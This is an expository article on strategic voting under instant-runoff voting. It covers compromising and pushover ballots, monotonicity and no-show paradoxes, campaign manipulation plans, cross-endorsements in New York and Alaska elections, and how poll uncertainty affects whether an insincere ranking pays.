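If everyone votes sincerely, D is eliminated first, then C, and A beats B 64 to 36. The ten C-D-B-A voters like A least. If they move B from third to first, C has only 15 first-choice votes and is eliminated. Those 15 ballots transfer to D, who overtakes A. A is then eliminated, and B beats D 61 to 39.

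The ten voters won because their move brought D back into the race and eliminated A, without changing the contest between A and B. Planning this would require an accurate forecast of every round. Laslier never saw the tactic succeed in his simulated elections, and he suggests treating the example as an academic curiosity.

### Pushover voting: the reply from C's supporters

Once six A-voters have switched, B is winning, which gives the 40 voters who rank C-B-A a reason to vote strategically too. They prefer C, and C would beat A in the final round, so they want A to survive instead of B. A is only two first-place votes behind B, and some of them can help close that gap by submitting A-C-B, with their last choice first. The outcome depends on how many do this.

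| C-voters who rank A first | First places (A, B, C) | Goes out first | Final | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29, 31, 40 | A | B 60, C 40 | B |
| 2 | 31, 31, 38 | A or B, by lot | | B or C |
| 3 | 32, 31, 37 | B | C 52, A 48 | C |
| 4 | 33, 31, 36 | B | C 51, A 49 | C |
| 5 | 34, 31, 35 | B | C 50, A 50 | C or A |
| 6 | 35, 31, 34 | B | A 51, C 49 | A |
| 8 | 37, 31, 32 | B | A 53, C 47 | A |
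| 10 | 39, 31, 30 | C | B 61, A 39 | B |

If three or four C-voters cast pushover votes, C wins. If five do, the final is a tie, and if six to eight do, the candidate they like least wins. If ten do, C is eliminated in the first round and B wins anyway.

The pushover strategy works only for a narrow range of switchers, because their ballots count against C in the final. When a C-voter ranks A first and A reaches the final, her ballot counts for A, which cuts C's margin over A by two votes. The group needs enough switchers to save A from elimination but few enough that C still beats A. A compromising A-voter doesn't have this problem, because her ballot counts for B against C in the final, just as her sincere ballot would have.

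The last sensible ranking in the three-candidate table, C-A-B for a voter whose true order is A-B-C, is the same maneuver with the letters exchanged. The voter's second choice can beat her first, her first can beat her third, and her second and third are nearly tied for last place.

### When more first places make a candidate lose

The row with three pushover votes also shows the best-known oddity of IRV, that ranking a candidate higher can make that candidate lose. C has 37 first places and wins. Suppose the three voters who submitted A-C-B switch to C-A-B. C now has 40 first places, A drops to 29 and is eliminated, and B beats C 60 to 40.

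A voting method is *monotonic*, in the usual sense, if raising a candidate on some ballots, with no other change, can never make that candidate lose. Reny's proof uses a stronger sense. IRV is not monotonic even in the usual sense. Woodall's 1994 article has a smaller example with 25 voters: ten rank A-B, eight rank B-C-A and seven rank C-A. IRV eliminates C first, and A beats B 17 to 8. If two of the B-C-A voters change to A-B-C, the first count is A 12, B 6, C 7. IRV now eliminates B, whose six ballots go to C, and C beats A 13 to 12.

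Extra first-place votes can hurt a candidate by eliminating a rival he would have beaten. When the two voters move A to the top, B loses two first-place votes and is eliminated instead of C. A could have beaten B, but he loses to C.

*Adding* new ballots that rank a candidate first, however, never hurts that candidate in a single-winner IRV count. If A was going to win, another candidate had the fewest votes in every round. The new ballots raise A's total in each round and leave the others' totals unchanged, so the same candidates are eliminated in the same order.

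IRV makes an optimal ballot harder to find. Dellis and Kröger point out that a voter who wants to help a candidate under a monotonic method need only consider ranking him higher. Under IRV, she must also consider ranking him lower, so she can't rule out even an odd ranking like C-A-B.

### When voting is worse than staying at home

In Woodall's example, the two B-C-A voters could have defeated A by staying home, without having to rank him first. The first count would then have been A 10, B 6, C 7. B would have been eliminated, and C would have beaten A 13 to 10. By turning out and voting honestly, they elected A, their last choice, instead of C, their second.

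This is the *no-show paradox*. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) quotes a common definition, under which a group of like-minded voters does better by abstaining than by voting according to its preferences. The paradox also occurs in the first example electorate. If 11 of the 35 A-voters had stayed home, the first count would have been A 24, B 25, C 40. A would have been eliminated, and B would have beaten C 49 to 40. Because all 35 voted, B was eliminated and C won.

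With the other 65 ballots held fixed, the result depends on how many A-B-C voters turn out:

| A-B-C voters who turn out | Winner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | C |
| 16 to 24 | B |
| 26 to 44 | C |
| 46 or more | A |

As turnout among A's supporters rises, the winner changes from C, their last choice, to B, their second, then back to C, and finally to A. Ties occur at turnouts of 15, 25 and 45, where the winner changes. Higher turnout hurts A's supporters when A has enough votes to eliminate B but too few to beat C.

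McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, show when adding identical ballots that all rank a losing candidate last can make that candidate win. With three candidates and complete rankings, this can happen if the candidate with the most first-place votes (the leader) is not the IRV winner and has more than twice as many first-place votes as there are ballots ranking the IRV winner first and the leader last.

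When 24 A-voters vote, B wins under IRV, C has the most first-place votes with 40, and ten ballots rank the candidates B-A-C, so both conditions hold. By their formula, adding 2 to 20 A-B-C ballots elects C, which gives the range of 26 to 44 A-voters in the table.

These effects also occur in real elections. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) finds both a monotonicity failure and a no-show paradox in that election.

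### Leaving places blank

A voter can truncate her ballot by ranking only some of the candidates, and it then drops out of the count once all of them are eliminated. Staying at home is the extreme form of truncation.

Leaving candidates unranked never helps a voter in a three-way race. Omitting only the last candidate changes nothing, as Woodall notes, because a ballot would reach that candidate only after both others were eliminated. If she omits her last two choices and her favorite is eliminated, she has no say in the final round between the other two. In a larger field, she also loses her say in the final round if her ballot runs out with two candidates remaining.

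A ballot that stops early can do better than the sincere ranking if it runs out while three or more candidates remain. Suppose the first electorate has a fourth candidate, D, and 11 of the 35 A-voters really have the order D-A-B-C, while everyone else ranks D last. D is eliminated first with 11 votes. If those ballots go to A, A has 35 votes, B is eliminated with 25, and C wins as before. If the 11 voters had listed only D, A would have had 24 votes to B's 25. A would have been eliminated, and B would have beaten C 49 to 40. Ranking A second did not hurt D, consistent with later-no-harm, but it elected C, the voters' last choice, instead of B, their third.

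The 11 voters would have done better to submit D-B-A-C than to leave rankings blank. B would then have 36 votes after D's elimination, A would be eliminated next, and B would beat C 60 to 40.

A voter who knows the other ballots can always add a name to a partly filled ballot without changing the winner. If she writes the name of the candidate who would win anyway in the first blank place, he gains a vote and nobody else's total changes, so he still wins.

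In a large election, uncertainty about other votes makes little difference to whether a voter should rank every candidate. Suppose she fills the blanks on her ballot in random order. When two remaining candidates are nearly tied, her ballot is equally likely to count for either, so the gains and losses cancel on average, unless she can predict which of the two is exactly one vote ahead. Random completion is then no worse than leaving blanks, and the best completion is at least as good as a random one. Woodall describes a related property of IRV, which treats an incomplete ballot as though it were divided equally among all the ways of completing it.

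Truncating a ballot can give a voter a better result than ranking every candidate sincerely, but a voter who knows enough to see that it would help usually knows enough to find a complete ranking that does as well.

### Any number of candidates

The list of 12 pivotal events grows quickly when more candidates stand. Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election*, gives a general formula for any number of candidates and any ballot length. He calls a ballot *directly* pivotal if ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, and *indirectly* pivotal if ranking a candidate makes a different one win.

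His example borrows the names of four candidates for Alaska's House seat in 2022 and invents the ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye-Begich-Palin-Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich-Bye-Palin-Peltola |
| 60,000 | Palin-Peltola-Begich-Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola-Bye-Begich-Palin |

Ties always break in Palin's favor and against Bye. Without another ballot, Bye is eliminated first. Begich and Palin are then tied at 60,000, so Begich is eliminated next. That leaves Palin and Peltola tied at 120,000, and Palin wins. One more ballot with Peltola first gives Peltola a 120,001 to 120,000 win, so that ballot is directly pivotal.

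Suppose the extra voter instead submits Bye-Begich-Palin, leaving Peltola unranked. Bye now has 30,001 votes, so Begich is eliminated instead. Begich's ballots transfer to Bye, who then has 60,001 votes, one more than Palin, so Palin is eliminated. Palin's 60,000 ballots transfer to Peltola, who wins easily. By ranking Bye first, the voter has elected the only candidate she did not rank.

If that was her true order, she would have done better not to vote. Ranking Palin first would also have kept Palin in front. Ranking Begich first would not have helped, since he would have overtaken Palin just as Bye did.

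Baltz's formula adds up all such possibilities, measured against not voting. Without the notation, the expected benefit of a ranking is the sum, over each place on the ballot, of two totals:

- for every order in which the other candidates could go out: P(that order) × P(a decisive tie in the final) × (value of the candidate in this place − value of the other finalist);
- for every order in which all the candidates could go out: P(that order) × P(a decisive tie to avoid elimination) × P(the new order that follows) × (value of the new winner − value of the old winner).

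The second total also sums over every new order that could follow. A place on the ballot contributes only in orders where everyone ranked above it has already been eliminated, and a blank place contributes zero. "A decisive tie" means that the candidate is either level and would have lost the tie-break without this ballot, or one vote behind and will win the tie-break once the ballot makes him level. Each case is weighted by one half.

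The first total covers only close finals. A ballot that saves a candidate in an early round is directly pivotal by definition if he goes on to win, but it must be counted in the second total for the sum to be complete. All nine first-round rows in the three-candidate table belong in the second total.

With five candidates, there are 24 orders to consider for the candidate in first place in the first total and 120 in the second, each with its own set of possible new orders. Baltz argues that this complexity comes from the method itself, not his notation. In the longer 2022 preprint of the article, he also suggests that indirect pivotality may be a reason to limit how many candidates a voter can rank. Such a limit seems likely to harm voters more than it would help them. They can already rank as few candidates as they like, and with a limit they would sometimes have no say in a final between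 two candidates they had no room to rank.

To write the formula, Baltz assumes that vote totals in different rounds are independent. He admits in the preprint that this is not entirely reasonable. The totals are clearly linked, because a candidate carries his first-round votes into the second. In the first electorate, 35 of A's 45 votes in the final came from the first round. The assumption matters most for the rankings that are hardest to judge. Pushover voting helps when a rival is weak enough to risk coming last in the first round but strong enough to win the final. If the polls have understated that rival's support, he is safer in the first round and stronger in the final, and multiplying two separate probabilities ignores this connection. Baltz's simulations, which found similar chances of being pivotal under IRV and plurality, rest on the same assumption.

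He replies that any particular link between rounds would be at least as strong an assumption, and that readers can substitute their own. A computer can do this without a formula by drawing many complete sets of ballots that fit the voter's beliefs, adding each sensible ranking in turn and running the count. *pivotprobs*, a software package by Eggers, provides methods for estimating pivotal probabilities under any voting system and any set of beliefs.

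## How campaigns and groups of voters can change an instant-runoff result

In a large election, a single ballot almost never changes the winner. Even in New York's close 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, Eric Adams won the final round by 7,197 votes. Overturning a result like that requires adding or changing thousands of ballots. Campaigns try to do this by turning out new voters or telling their supporters whom else to rank. Voters can also do it if enough of them make the same switch. When a group changes its ballots and gets a winner whom all its members prefer, theorists call it coalitional manipulation.

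### Helping a rival stay in the race

Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson (2024), in *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting*, calculate the smallest number of new ballots that would make a given candidate win. One of their examples is the 2020 race for District 7 on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Here is the count once only Joel Engardio, Myrna Melgar and Vilaska Nguyen were left:

| Candidate | Three candidates left | Final round | Final round with 798 more votes for Nguyen |
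|---|---|---|---|
| Engardio | 14,119 | 16,370 | 18,169 |
| Melgar | 11,652 | 18,561 | out |
| Nguyen | 10,855 | out | 17,361 |

Engardio lost the final round to Melgar by 2,191 votes because Nguyen's ballots favored Melgar over him by three to one. He could have won with 2,192 more votes of his own, or with 798 more votes for Nguyen, which would have eliminated Melgar instead of Nguyen. Melgar's ballots split more evenly, with 5,708 going to Nguyen and 4,050 to Engardio, so Engardio would have won by 808. A campaign that sought those extra votes for Nguyen would be organizing pushover voting.

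The plan also has an upper limit, because with 1,607 extra votes Nguyen would have beaten Engardio. If the campaign had used its own supporters instead of new voters, the range would have been far narrower, as it was in the first example electorate. Switching 798 to 802 supporters would have worked, but switching 804 would have elected Nguyen.

Melgar's supporters could have caused the same upset by accident. If 399 of those who ranked Nguyen second had ranked him first, Melgar would have been eliminated and Engardio, their last choice, would have won.

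To find the plan that adds the fewest ballots in general, Deshpande and colleagues fix an order in which the candidates might be eliminated and work through it round by round. Whenever a candidate who is supposed to survive would come last, they add just enough ballots ranking that candidate first. If that candidate is eliminated later, they reuse those ballots by listing the next candidate who needs help below. They repeat this for every order that could matter and keep the smallest plan.

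With one seat to fill, a plan that elects a candidate with the fewest new ballots never needs to rank anyone below that candidate, because a ballot that reaches the winner stays there. Some plans can leave the winner off too. In District 7, for example, the plan that elects Engardio with the fewest new ballots doesn't need to rank him.

The rule has an exception in elections that fill several seats by the single transferable vote. When a candidate passes the quota for a seat, the surplus votes transfer at a reduced value, so it is usually wasteful to rank a winner above someone else. But a candidate with few first choices and many later ones may need extra ballots to survive the early rounds, and then pass the quota on transfers alone. The extra ballots then become surplus and can help the next candidate ranked on them. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) has no surplus to transfer, so the exception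 cannot arise.

### Thirteen Republicans and an uncertain poll

The San Francisco plan relies on the final count, which no campaign has in advance. Deshpande and colleagues tested what happens when a campaign has only a poll. They used a September 2023 poll by FairVote and the polling firm WPA Intelligence, in which 801 likely Republican primary voters ranked 13 candidates for president.

In a simulated instant runoff, Nikki Haley rose from fifth place to second, largely because of votes transferred from Chris Christie. Donald Trump had 47.6% of first choices, Ron DeSantis 12.7%, Vivek Ramaswamy 12.6%, Christie 8.5% and Haley 7.7%. When Christie was eliminated, he had 10.8% and Haley had 11.9%, and 8.4 points of his support went to her. She lost the final round to Trump, 37.7% to 62.3%.

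To finish second instead, DeSantis could add 6.63% to the total vote, all for himself, or 2.87%, with 2% for Christie and 0.87% for himself. With the second option, Christie would outlast Haley, and DeSantis would outlast both because Haley's supporters were much less likely to rank Christie next than Christie's supporters were to rank Haley next. DeSantis needs the 0.87% to avoid being eliminated before Christie. Ramaswamy could finish second by adding 1.25% for Christie or 4.25% for himself.

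None of this would have beaten Trump. He had too many first choices for anyone to get him eliminated early, so the others had to beat him in the final round, and each did best by adding to their own first choices. DeSantis needed 12.87%, Ramaswamy 17.75%, Haley 24.8% and Christie 36.35%.

A poll of 801 people is also an unreliable guide to the order of elimination, since some of the simulated rounds were decided by 0.1 or 0.2 points. To measure this uncertainty, the researchers drew 1,000 new samples from the respondents, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once, and applied each candidate's plan to every sample. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each candidate finished in the top two with Trump.

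| Added ballots | Haley | Ramaswamy | DeSantis | Christie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 24.4 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Ramaswamy's plan: Christie 1.25% | 46.7 | 38.6 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| DeSantis's plan: Christie 2%, DeSantis 0.87% | 33.1 | 38.1 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Christie's plan: Christie 3.75%, DeSantis 0.87% | 11.5 | 37.9 | 23.8 | 26.8 |

DeSantis's plan put him in second place in fewer than one sample in five, and it put Ramaswamy there almost twice as often. DeSantis would have done slightly better under Christie's plan than under his own. Adding his name below Christie's on the extra ballots would have raised his success rate to 27.5%, because he would have received those votes whenever Christie was eliminated before him.

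Real polls are less accurate than this test assumes. Deshpande and colleagues cite research on ordinary polls that found errors about twice as large as the stated margin, because samples are skewed and people change their minds. Adding first-place votes for oneself is the only plan that can never backfire. A candidate who adds votes for a rival may lose to that rival by fewer votes than he added.

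### Do real elections reward such plans?

*Simpler Than You Think* applies an improved version of the same method to the ballots of 110 real elections: 54 Democratic primaries in New York City in 2021, 52 Alaska contests in 2024 and four multi-winner council races in Portland, Oregon. Wherever a candidate could win by adding less than 20% to the vote, the plan that needed the fewest added votes was to add only first-place votes for that candidate. In Alaska this held at every level the researchers tested, up to doubling the vote.

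In eleven of the New York races, a candidate needed fewer added votes if some went to a rival, but the total was still above 20%, and a campaign able to add that many would hardly need this strategy. The reduction was sometimes tiny. In City Council District 18, the fourth-placed candidate needed 27.9% alone, or 27.4% if 2.4 points of that went to the runner-up. The largest reduction the study describes was in District 23, where the fourth-placed candidate could cut the total from 27.0% to 20.3%.

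The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Most of the Republican plans that relied on Christie aimed at second place, while the 2026 study covers only winning. In the Republican poll, too, the best way for a candidate to win outright was to add votes for themselves. In the largest fields, the 2026 study could search only up to a limit on added votes, as low as 8.5% in New York and 4.7% in Portland, so it may have missed plans there that needed more.

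San Francisco's District 7 election, which is not among the 110, is an exception to the pattern. Engardio would have needed 2.2% of the vote if he helped Nguyen, compared with 6% if he helped himself. Such opportunities exist in real elections, but they are uncommon, and a campaign would struggle to spot one beforehand.

The study also counts only new ballots. That suits a campaign deciding whom to bring to the polls, but it doesn't show whether people who already plan to vote could get a better result by ranking the candidates differently.

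### Cross-endorsements

Campaigns can use cross-endorsement, in which two candidates each ask their supporters to rank the other second. This is safer than having supporters rank a rival first, because neither candidate loses first-choice votes and a voter's lower rankings cannot hurt a candidate ranked above them.

Deshpande and colleagues assume that a candidate can influence only the part of a supporter's ballot below his own name. They prove that if everyone knew how all the votes would fall, a pact of this kind could not help every member. The first member to be eliminated receives no votes from his partners, because their ballots are still counting for them.

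In the first example electorate, B is eliminated first and C beats A 55 to 45. If B endorses A and six of the 15 B-C-A voters rank A second as a result, A wins 51 to 49. B gains nothing, and the six voters have helped elect their last choice. An endorsement helps voters if it tells them something about a candidate they hadn't considered, but not if they follow it against their own opinion.

The proof no longer rules out a gain for every partner if they don't know who will be eliminated first. Suppose two partners each have an even chance of being the one who reaches the final round, and the pact raises the finalist's chance of winning that round from 40% to 60%. Before the election, the pact raises each partner's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, although at most one of them will end up benefiting. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that uncertainty is the reason to form such a pact.

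They also argue that no partner's vote can fall as a result, but that is true only if the order of elimination stays the same. Suppose A has 32 first places, B 12, C 26 and D 30. B's supporters rank C second, D's prefer A to C, and C's prefer D to A. B goes out first, and C rises to 38. D then goes out, and A beats C 62 to 38. If A and B make a pact and B's supporters rank A second, A rises to 44, but C now goes out instead of D, and D beats A 56 to 44. The extra support makes A lose, which is called a monotonicity failure. This requires unusual numbers, so a pact is probably still worthwhile for most candidates.

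### New York, 2021 and 2025

The best-known pact of this kind came in New York's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary. On 13 June, the day before early voting began, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander endorsed each other against the frontrunner, Andrew Cuomo. According to CBS News' *Brad Lander, Zohran Mamdani cross-endorse each other in NYC mayor's race*, each wanted voters to rank him first, the other second and Cuomo not at all.

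"I believe it will help me to win," Lander said, adding that Mamdani believed the same about himself (Spectrum In Focus (2025)). Both beliefs could be reasonable before the vote, but Lander had much less to gain because he had little chance of outlasting Mamdani. In the last Emerson College Polling survey, Cuomo had 35%, Mamdani 32% and Lander 13%.

Mamdani led Cuomo 44% to 37% on first choices and won the final round by 573,169 votes to 443,229 (NYC Board of Elections, *Official Ranked Choice Rounds*, 2025). Hutchinson and Mohamud (2025), in *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries*, used the ballot records to measure how closely voters had followed the advice. Among Mamdani's voters, 65% ranked Lander second, and 40% of Lander's voters ranked Mamdani second. When Lander was eliminated, 61% of his ballots transferred to Mamdani and 20% to Cuomo, and the other 19% ranked neither.

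Only one partner gained votes, as the proof requires. Mamdani was never eliminated, so his supporters' second-place rankings for Lander were never counted. They might have mattered if Lander had reached the final round instead of Mamdani, since the ballots show that Lander would also have beaten Cuomo head-to-head.

The pact probably did not decide the election. Mamdani led by seven points on first choices and would have won even if the other candidates' ballots had split evenly between him and Cuomo. Hutchinson and Mohamud work for the campaign group FairVote, but they acknowledge that the effect of such a pact is hard to measure. Candidates who endorse each other usually agree on policy, so many of their supporters would have ranked both anyway.

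Other endorsements that year suggest that voters follow advice mainly when it fits what they already think. Whitney Tilson, a centrist like Cuomo, said he would rank Cuomo second, and 67% of his votes went to Cuomo when Tilson was eliminated. Jessica Ramos, a progressive who had once called for Cuomo's resignation, also endorsed him. Of the voters who ranked her first, 25% ended up with Cuomo and 27% with Mamdani.

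Two pacts further down the ballot failed. When Calvin Sun was eliminated from the race for Manhattan borough president, 34% of his votes went to his pact partner, Keith Powers, and 24% to the leader, Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who still won. In City Council District 4, votes transferred from Ben Wetzler put Vanessa Aronson narrowly ahead, but she lost the final round 53% to 47%.

A pact would have mattered more in 2021. Lander said in 2025 that Adams had become mayor largely because his two main rivals hadn't joined forces, and the official count partly supports this. When Maya Wiley was eliminated in the next-to-last round, 130,384 of her ballots went to Kathryn Garcia and 49,856 to Adams. The other 74,488 ranked neither. Garcia lost by 7,197 votes, so a net gain of about one vote for every ten of those 74,488 ballots would have elected her. *Simpler Than You Think* estimates that Garcia would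 probably have won if the voters whose ballots ran out had ranked more candidates, in the pattern of others with the same first choice. The runner-up would probably have won in only two of the other 109 elections in the paper.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska's special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives shows what a group of ordinary voters could have done. Adam Graham-Squire and David McCune reconstructed the ballots in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, leaving out write-ins:

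| First choice | Votes | Second choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mary Peltola (Democrat) | 75,799 | Begich 47,407; Palin 4,645; none 23,747 |
| Sarah Palin (Republican) | 58,973 | Begich 34,049; Peltola 3,652; none 21,272 |
| Nick Begich (Republican) | 53,810 | Palin 27,053; Peltola 15,467; none 11,290 |

Begich was eliminated first, and Peltola beat Palin 91,266 to 86,026 in the final round. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, since voters preferred him to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. Palin reached the final round even though she lost head-to-head to both opponents.

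If the ballots were sincere, the voters with the most to gain from compromising were the 34,049 who ranked Palin first and Begich second. Their last choice, Peltola, won. Begich trailed Palin by 5,163 votes, so 2,582 of these voters, about one in 13, could have elected him by ranking him first.

Palin's supporters were in the same position as A's supporters in the first example electorate, and Peltola's supporters would have had the same reply as C's. If exactly 2,582 Palin voters had compromised, two Peltola voters could have undone it by ranking Palin first. But if more than 2,620 Peltola voters had done this, Palin would have won. If about 3,900 Palin voters had compromised, no such reply could have worked.

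Other changes to the ballots would also have changed the winner, and some of them look perverse:

| Change | Voters required | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Palin-Begich-Peltola voters rank Begich first | 2,582 or more | Begich |
| Palin-Begich-Peltola voters stay at home | 5,164 to 8,407 | Begich |
| Voters who ranked only Palin put Peltola first and Palin second | 5,164 to 8,407 | Begich |
| Voters who ranked only Begich add Palin second | 5,241 or more | Palin |

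Graham-Squire and McCune illustrate the second and third rows with 6,000 voters each. In the third row, 6,000 of Palin's supporters switch to Peltola, who then loses the seat. Palin drops to 52,973 votes and is eliminated before Begich, who picks up 34,049 of Palin's ballots and beats Peltola 87,859 to 85,451. If more than 8,408 had switched, Peltola would have beaten Begich.

The second row shows the no-show paradox. Graham-Squire and McCune call the Alaska case the first documented in an American ranked-choice election. Staying home would have been a poor way for these voters to elect Begich, because it would have taken twice as many of them as compromising and would have failed if more than 8,407 had done it.

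The last row shows what the two Republicans might have achieved by endorsing each other. Fewer than half of the 11,290 voters who ranked only Begich would have had to add Palin for her to win. But Begich would still have been eliminated first, so the endorsements would have helped only Palin, whom most voters ranked below either opponent.

Few Palin supporters could have known that ranking Begich first was in their interest. They had to expect Palin to lose to Peltola, Begich to beat Peltola, and Palin's lead over Begich, which was less than three points, to be small enough to reverse. Rosenman and Liang (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls*, drew thousands of simulated polls from the actual Alaska ballots, so that chance was the only source of error. Even with 1,000 respondents, 92% of the margins that decided eliminations were smaller than the poll's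 margin of error.

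## What polls must tell a voter before an insincere ranking pays

The Palin supporters who could have stopped Peltola by ranking Begich first would have had to predict that Palin would lose to Peltola one-to-one, that Begich would beat Peltola, and that Begich would be eliminated first without their votes. A voter in that position has a few polls at best, and she must judge whether they justify not ranking her favorite first.

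### A and B tied for last place

Suppose a voter's true order is A-B-C, and a win for A is worth 1 to her, a win for C is worth 0, and a win for B is worth *u*, a number in between. Any three values can be put on this scale. In the opening section, the voter who valued the candidates at 10, 9 and 0 has a *u* of 0.9, and the one who valued them at 10, 1 and 0 has a *u* of 0.1.

Suppose C is sure to reach the final round, and A and B are tied for last, so her ballot decides which of them joins C there. If she ranks A first, her expected benefit is P(A beats C) × 1. If she ranks B first, it is P(B beats C) × *u*. B-A-C is therefore the better ballot when

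*u* > P(A beats C) / P(B beats C).

The probability of the tie doesn't appear in the rule because a less likely tie reduces the voter's expected gain and expected loss in the same proportion. If A has no chance against C, the ratio is zero, and anyone who prefers B to C should compromise. If A would do at least as well as B against C, the ratio is 1 or more, and nobody should compromise.

Now suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people to choose between each pair of candidates, and B leads C by 53% to 47%. Chance alone gives the lead in such a question a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If sampling is the only source of error, a six-point lead means that B has about a 97% chance of really being ahead. The threshold for compromising then depends on how A does against C:

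| A against C in the poll | Chance that A beats C | B-A-C is better if *u* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 48–52 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 49–51 | 26% | 0.27 |
| 50–50 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 51–49 | 74% | 0.76 |
| 53–47 | 97% | 1.00 |

A voter with *u* = 0.6 should compromise if the poll shows A tied with C, but not if it shows A one point higher.

Strictly, the voter should estimate both probabilities on the assumption that A and B are tied for last. If the poll has A ten points ahead of B, a tie would mean that the poll overstated A's support, understated B's, or both. A's chances against C are then probably worse than the poll suggests, and B's are better. A voter who uses the raw figures will tend to set her threshold too high.

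### Adding the other close calls

A and B are not the only candidates who can tie. The list of 12 pivotal events includes several in which ranking B first is a mistake, and a voter has to weigh those too. Write *x* for P(A beats C), *y* for P(B beats C) and *z* for P(A beats B). The choice between A-B-C and B-A-C matters in four kinds of close contest:

| Close contest | Value of ranking B first instead of A |
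|---|---|
| A and B for last place | *yu* − *x* |
| B and C for last place | *z* + (1 − *z*)*u* − *x* |
| A and C for last place | *yu* − *z* − (1 − *z*)*u* |
| A and B in the final round | *u* − 1 |

In the second row, ranking B first may produce a final between A and B, worth *z* + (1 − *z*)*u* to the voter, instead of one between A and C, worth *x*. The values in the last two rows are never positive.

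To choose a ballot, she multiplies each value by the probability that her switch would change that contest, then adds the four results. If the total is above zero, B-A-C is better. Her switch counts double in the two contests between A and B because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

Here are four invented polls of 1,000 people. In all of them, A trails C 48–52 head to head, B leads C 53–47, and A and B are tied. The polls differ only in first choices. The middle columns break down the cases in which her switch would change one of the four contests, assuming that sampling is the only source of error and that the head-to-head results are independent of the first-choice totals.

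| First choices (A, B, C) | A and B for last | A and C for last | B and C for last | A and B in the final | B-A-C is better if *u* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 40 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.11 |
| 31, 34, 35 | 73% | 17% | 4% | 6% | 0.24 |
| 31, 35, 34 | 38% | 41% | 5% | 17% | 0.52 |
| 31, 36, 33 | 11% | 59% | 2% | 28% | 0.85 |

A voter with *u* = 0.4 should rank B first if the poll puts B at 34% and C at 35%, but she should return to her true order if one percentage point moves from C to B. With C at 40%, C is certain to reach the final, so only the contest between A and B for the other place matters. When C might come last, A needs her first-place vote to stay ahead of C and, if C is eliminated, her vote in the final against B.

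The table leaves out the pushover ballot, C-A-B. It pays only when A would beat C, which has a 10% chance here.

### What a poll would have to report

First-choice totals show which candidates might tie for last place, but not which of them could win the final round. In the first example electorate, the totals are 35 for A, 25 for B and 40 for C, and A's supporters can elect B by ranking B first because B would beat C 60 to 40. If 20 of those 35 supporters ranked C second instead of B, the first-choice totals would be the same, but C would beat B 60 to 40, and the other 15 could not elect B by ranking B first.

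Some pollsters ask for full rankings and publish a simulated count, which shows one order of elimination and one final round, in this case C against A. The voter needs to know how B would do against C, but the simulated count doesn't show this because B is eliminated before the final round. She needs the head-to-head results for every pair of candidates, or the rankings themselves.

Baltz points out that his formula for the value of a ballot needs only the rankings that people expect others to submit, so a poll that asks for rankings could supply the data. Kapoor and Staecker (2024), in *Ahead of the Count*, describe a program for predicting instant-runoff elections while officials are still counting. It calculates the probability of every possible order of elimination from uncertain vote totals for every ranking. A voter could use the same calculation before the election to find which ties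 are likely.

### Compromising survives a bad poll, and pushover voting doesn't

A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points on each candidate's share. The margin on the gap between two candidates can be larger, close to five points in a race like the first electorate's. Here, each of that electorate's 100 voters stands for 1% of a large electorate, and the poll shows A on 35%, B on 25% and C on 40%.

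The compromising plan works if at least 6 of A's 35 supporters rank B first. If A really has 38 supporters and B has 22, at least 9 must switch, and if A has 32 and B has 28, at least 3 must. If 15 switch, B has 40 first places to A's 20, so the poll would have to be wrong about the gap between them by 20 points for A to survive. B also leads C by 20 points in the final, so it would take an equally large error for C to win.

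C's supporters have a much harder task. Once six A-voters have switched and the first choices are A 29, B 31 and C 40, the pushover reply works only if three or four of the 100 voters use it. In a large electorate, the share must be more than 2% and less than 5% of all voters.

Suppose C's campaign somehow gets exactly 3.5% of the electorate to do this. Errors in the poll could then produce any of three winners:

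| Winner | Sampling error only | Errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| C, as planned | 58% | 38% |
| B, because A still goes out first | 27% | 38% |
| A, the last choice of C's supporters | 15% | 24% |

The right-hand column is closer to the record of real polls. Even with no pushover votes, A might outlast B because the poll was wrong, and C would then probably win. That gives C about a 21% chance of winning if sampling error is the only error, and about 31% with the larger errors. With sampling error alone, the plan beats doing nothing only for supporters of C who value B at less than about 0.7 on the scale from A to C. With the larger errors, the limit drops to about 0.25.

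Both columns also assume that voters follow the plan exactly. If 5.5% of the electorate cast pushover votes, A becomes the most likely winner, with about a 60% chance even if the polls have only sampling error. DeSantis's plan for second place in the Republican primary poll was fragile for the same reason.

### When like-minded voters copy the idea

If a voter has a good reason to rank B first, so does everyone who shares her preferences, and she can't tell how many of them will act on it. Slinko and White (2013) studied this problem in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?* They call a strategic vote *unsafe* if some number of like-minded voters, by casting it, would get a result they like less than if they had all voted sincerely. Their model assumes that everyone else votes sincerely.

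Slinko and White give an example of a Borda count with 94 voters. Sincere ballots give A 96 points, B 99 and C 87, so B wins. Seventeen voters have the order A-B-C, and each of them can bury B by submitting A-C-B, which moves a point from B to C. If between four and eight of them do, A wins. If ten or more do, their last choice, C, wins. Slinko and White call this *overshooting*.

Strategic voting can also backfire when too few voters do it, which is called *undershooting*. In a five-candidate Borda election with 41 voters, sincere ballots give C 110 points, E 109 and B 102. Voters who prefer the order A-B-C-D-E can try to elect B by submitting B-A-D-C-E. If eight or more do it, B wins. If only two to six do it, C falls behind E but B doesn't gain enough points to win, so E, their last choice, wins.

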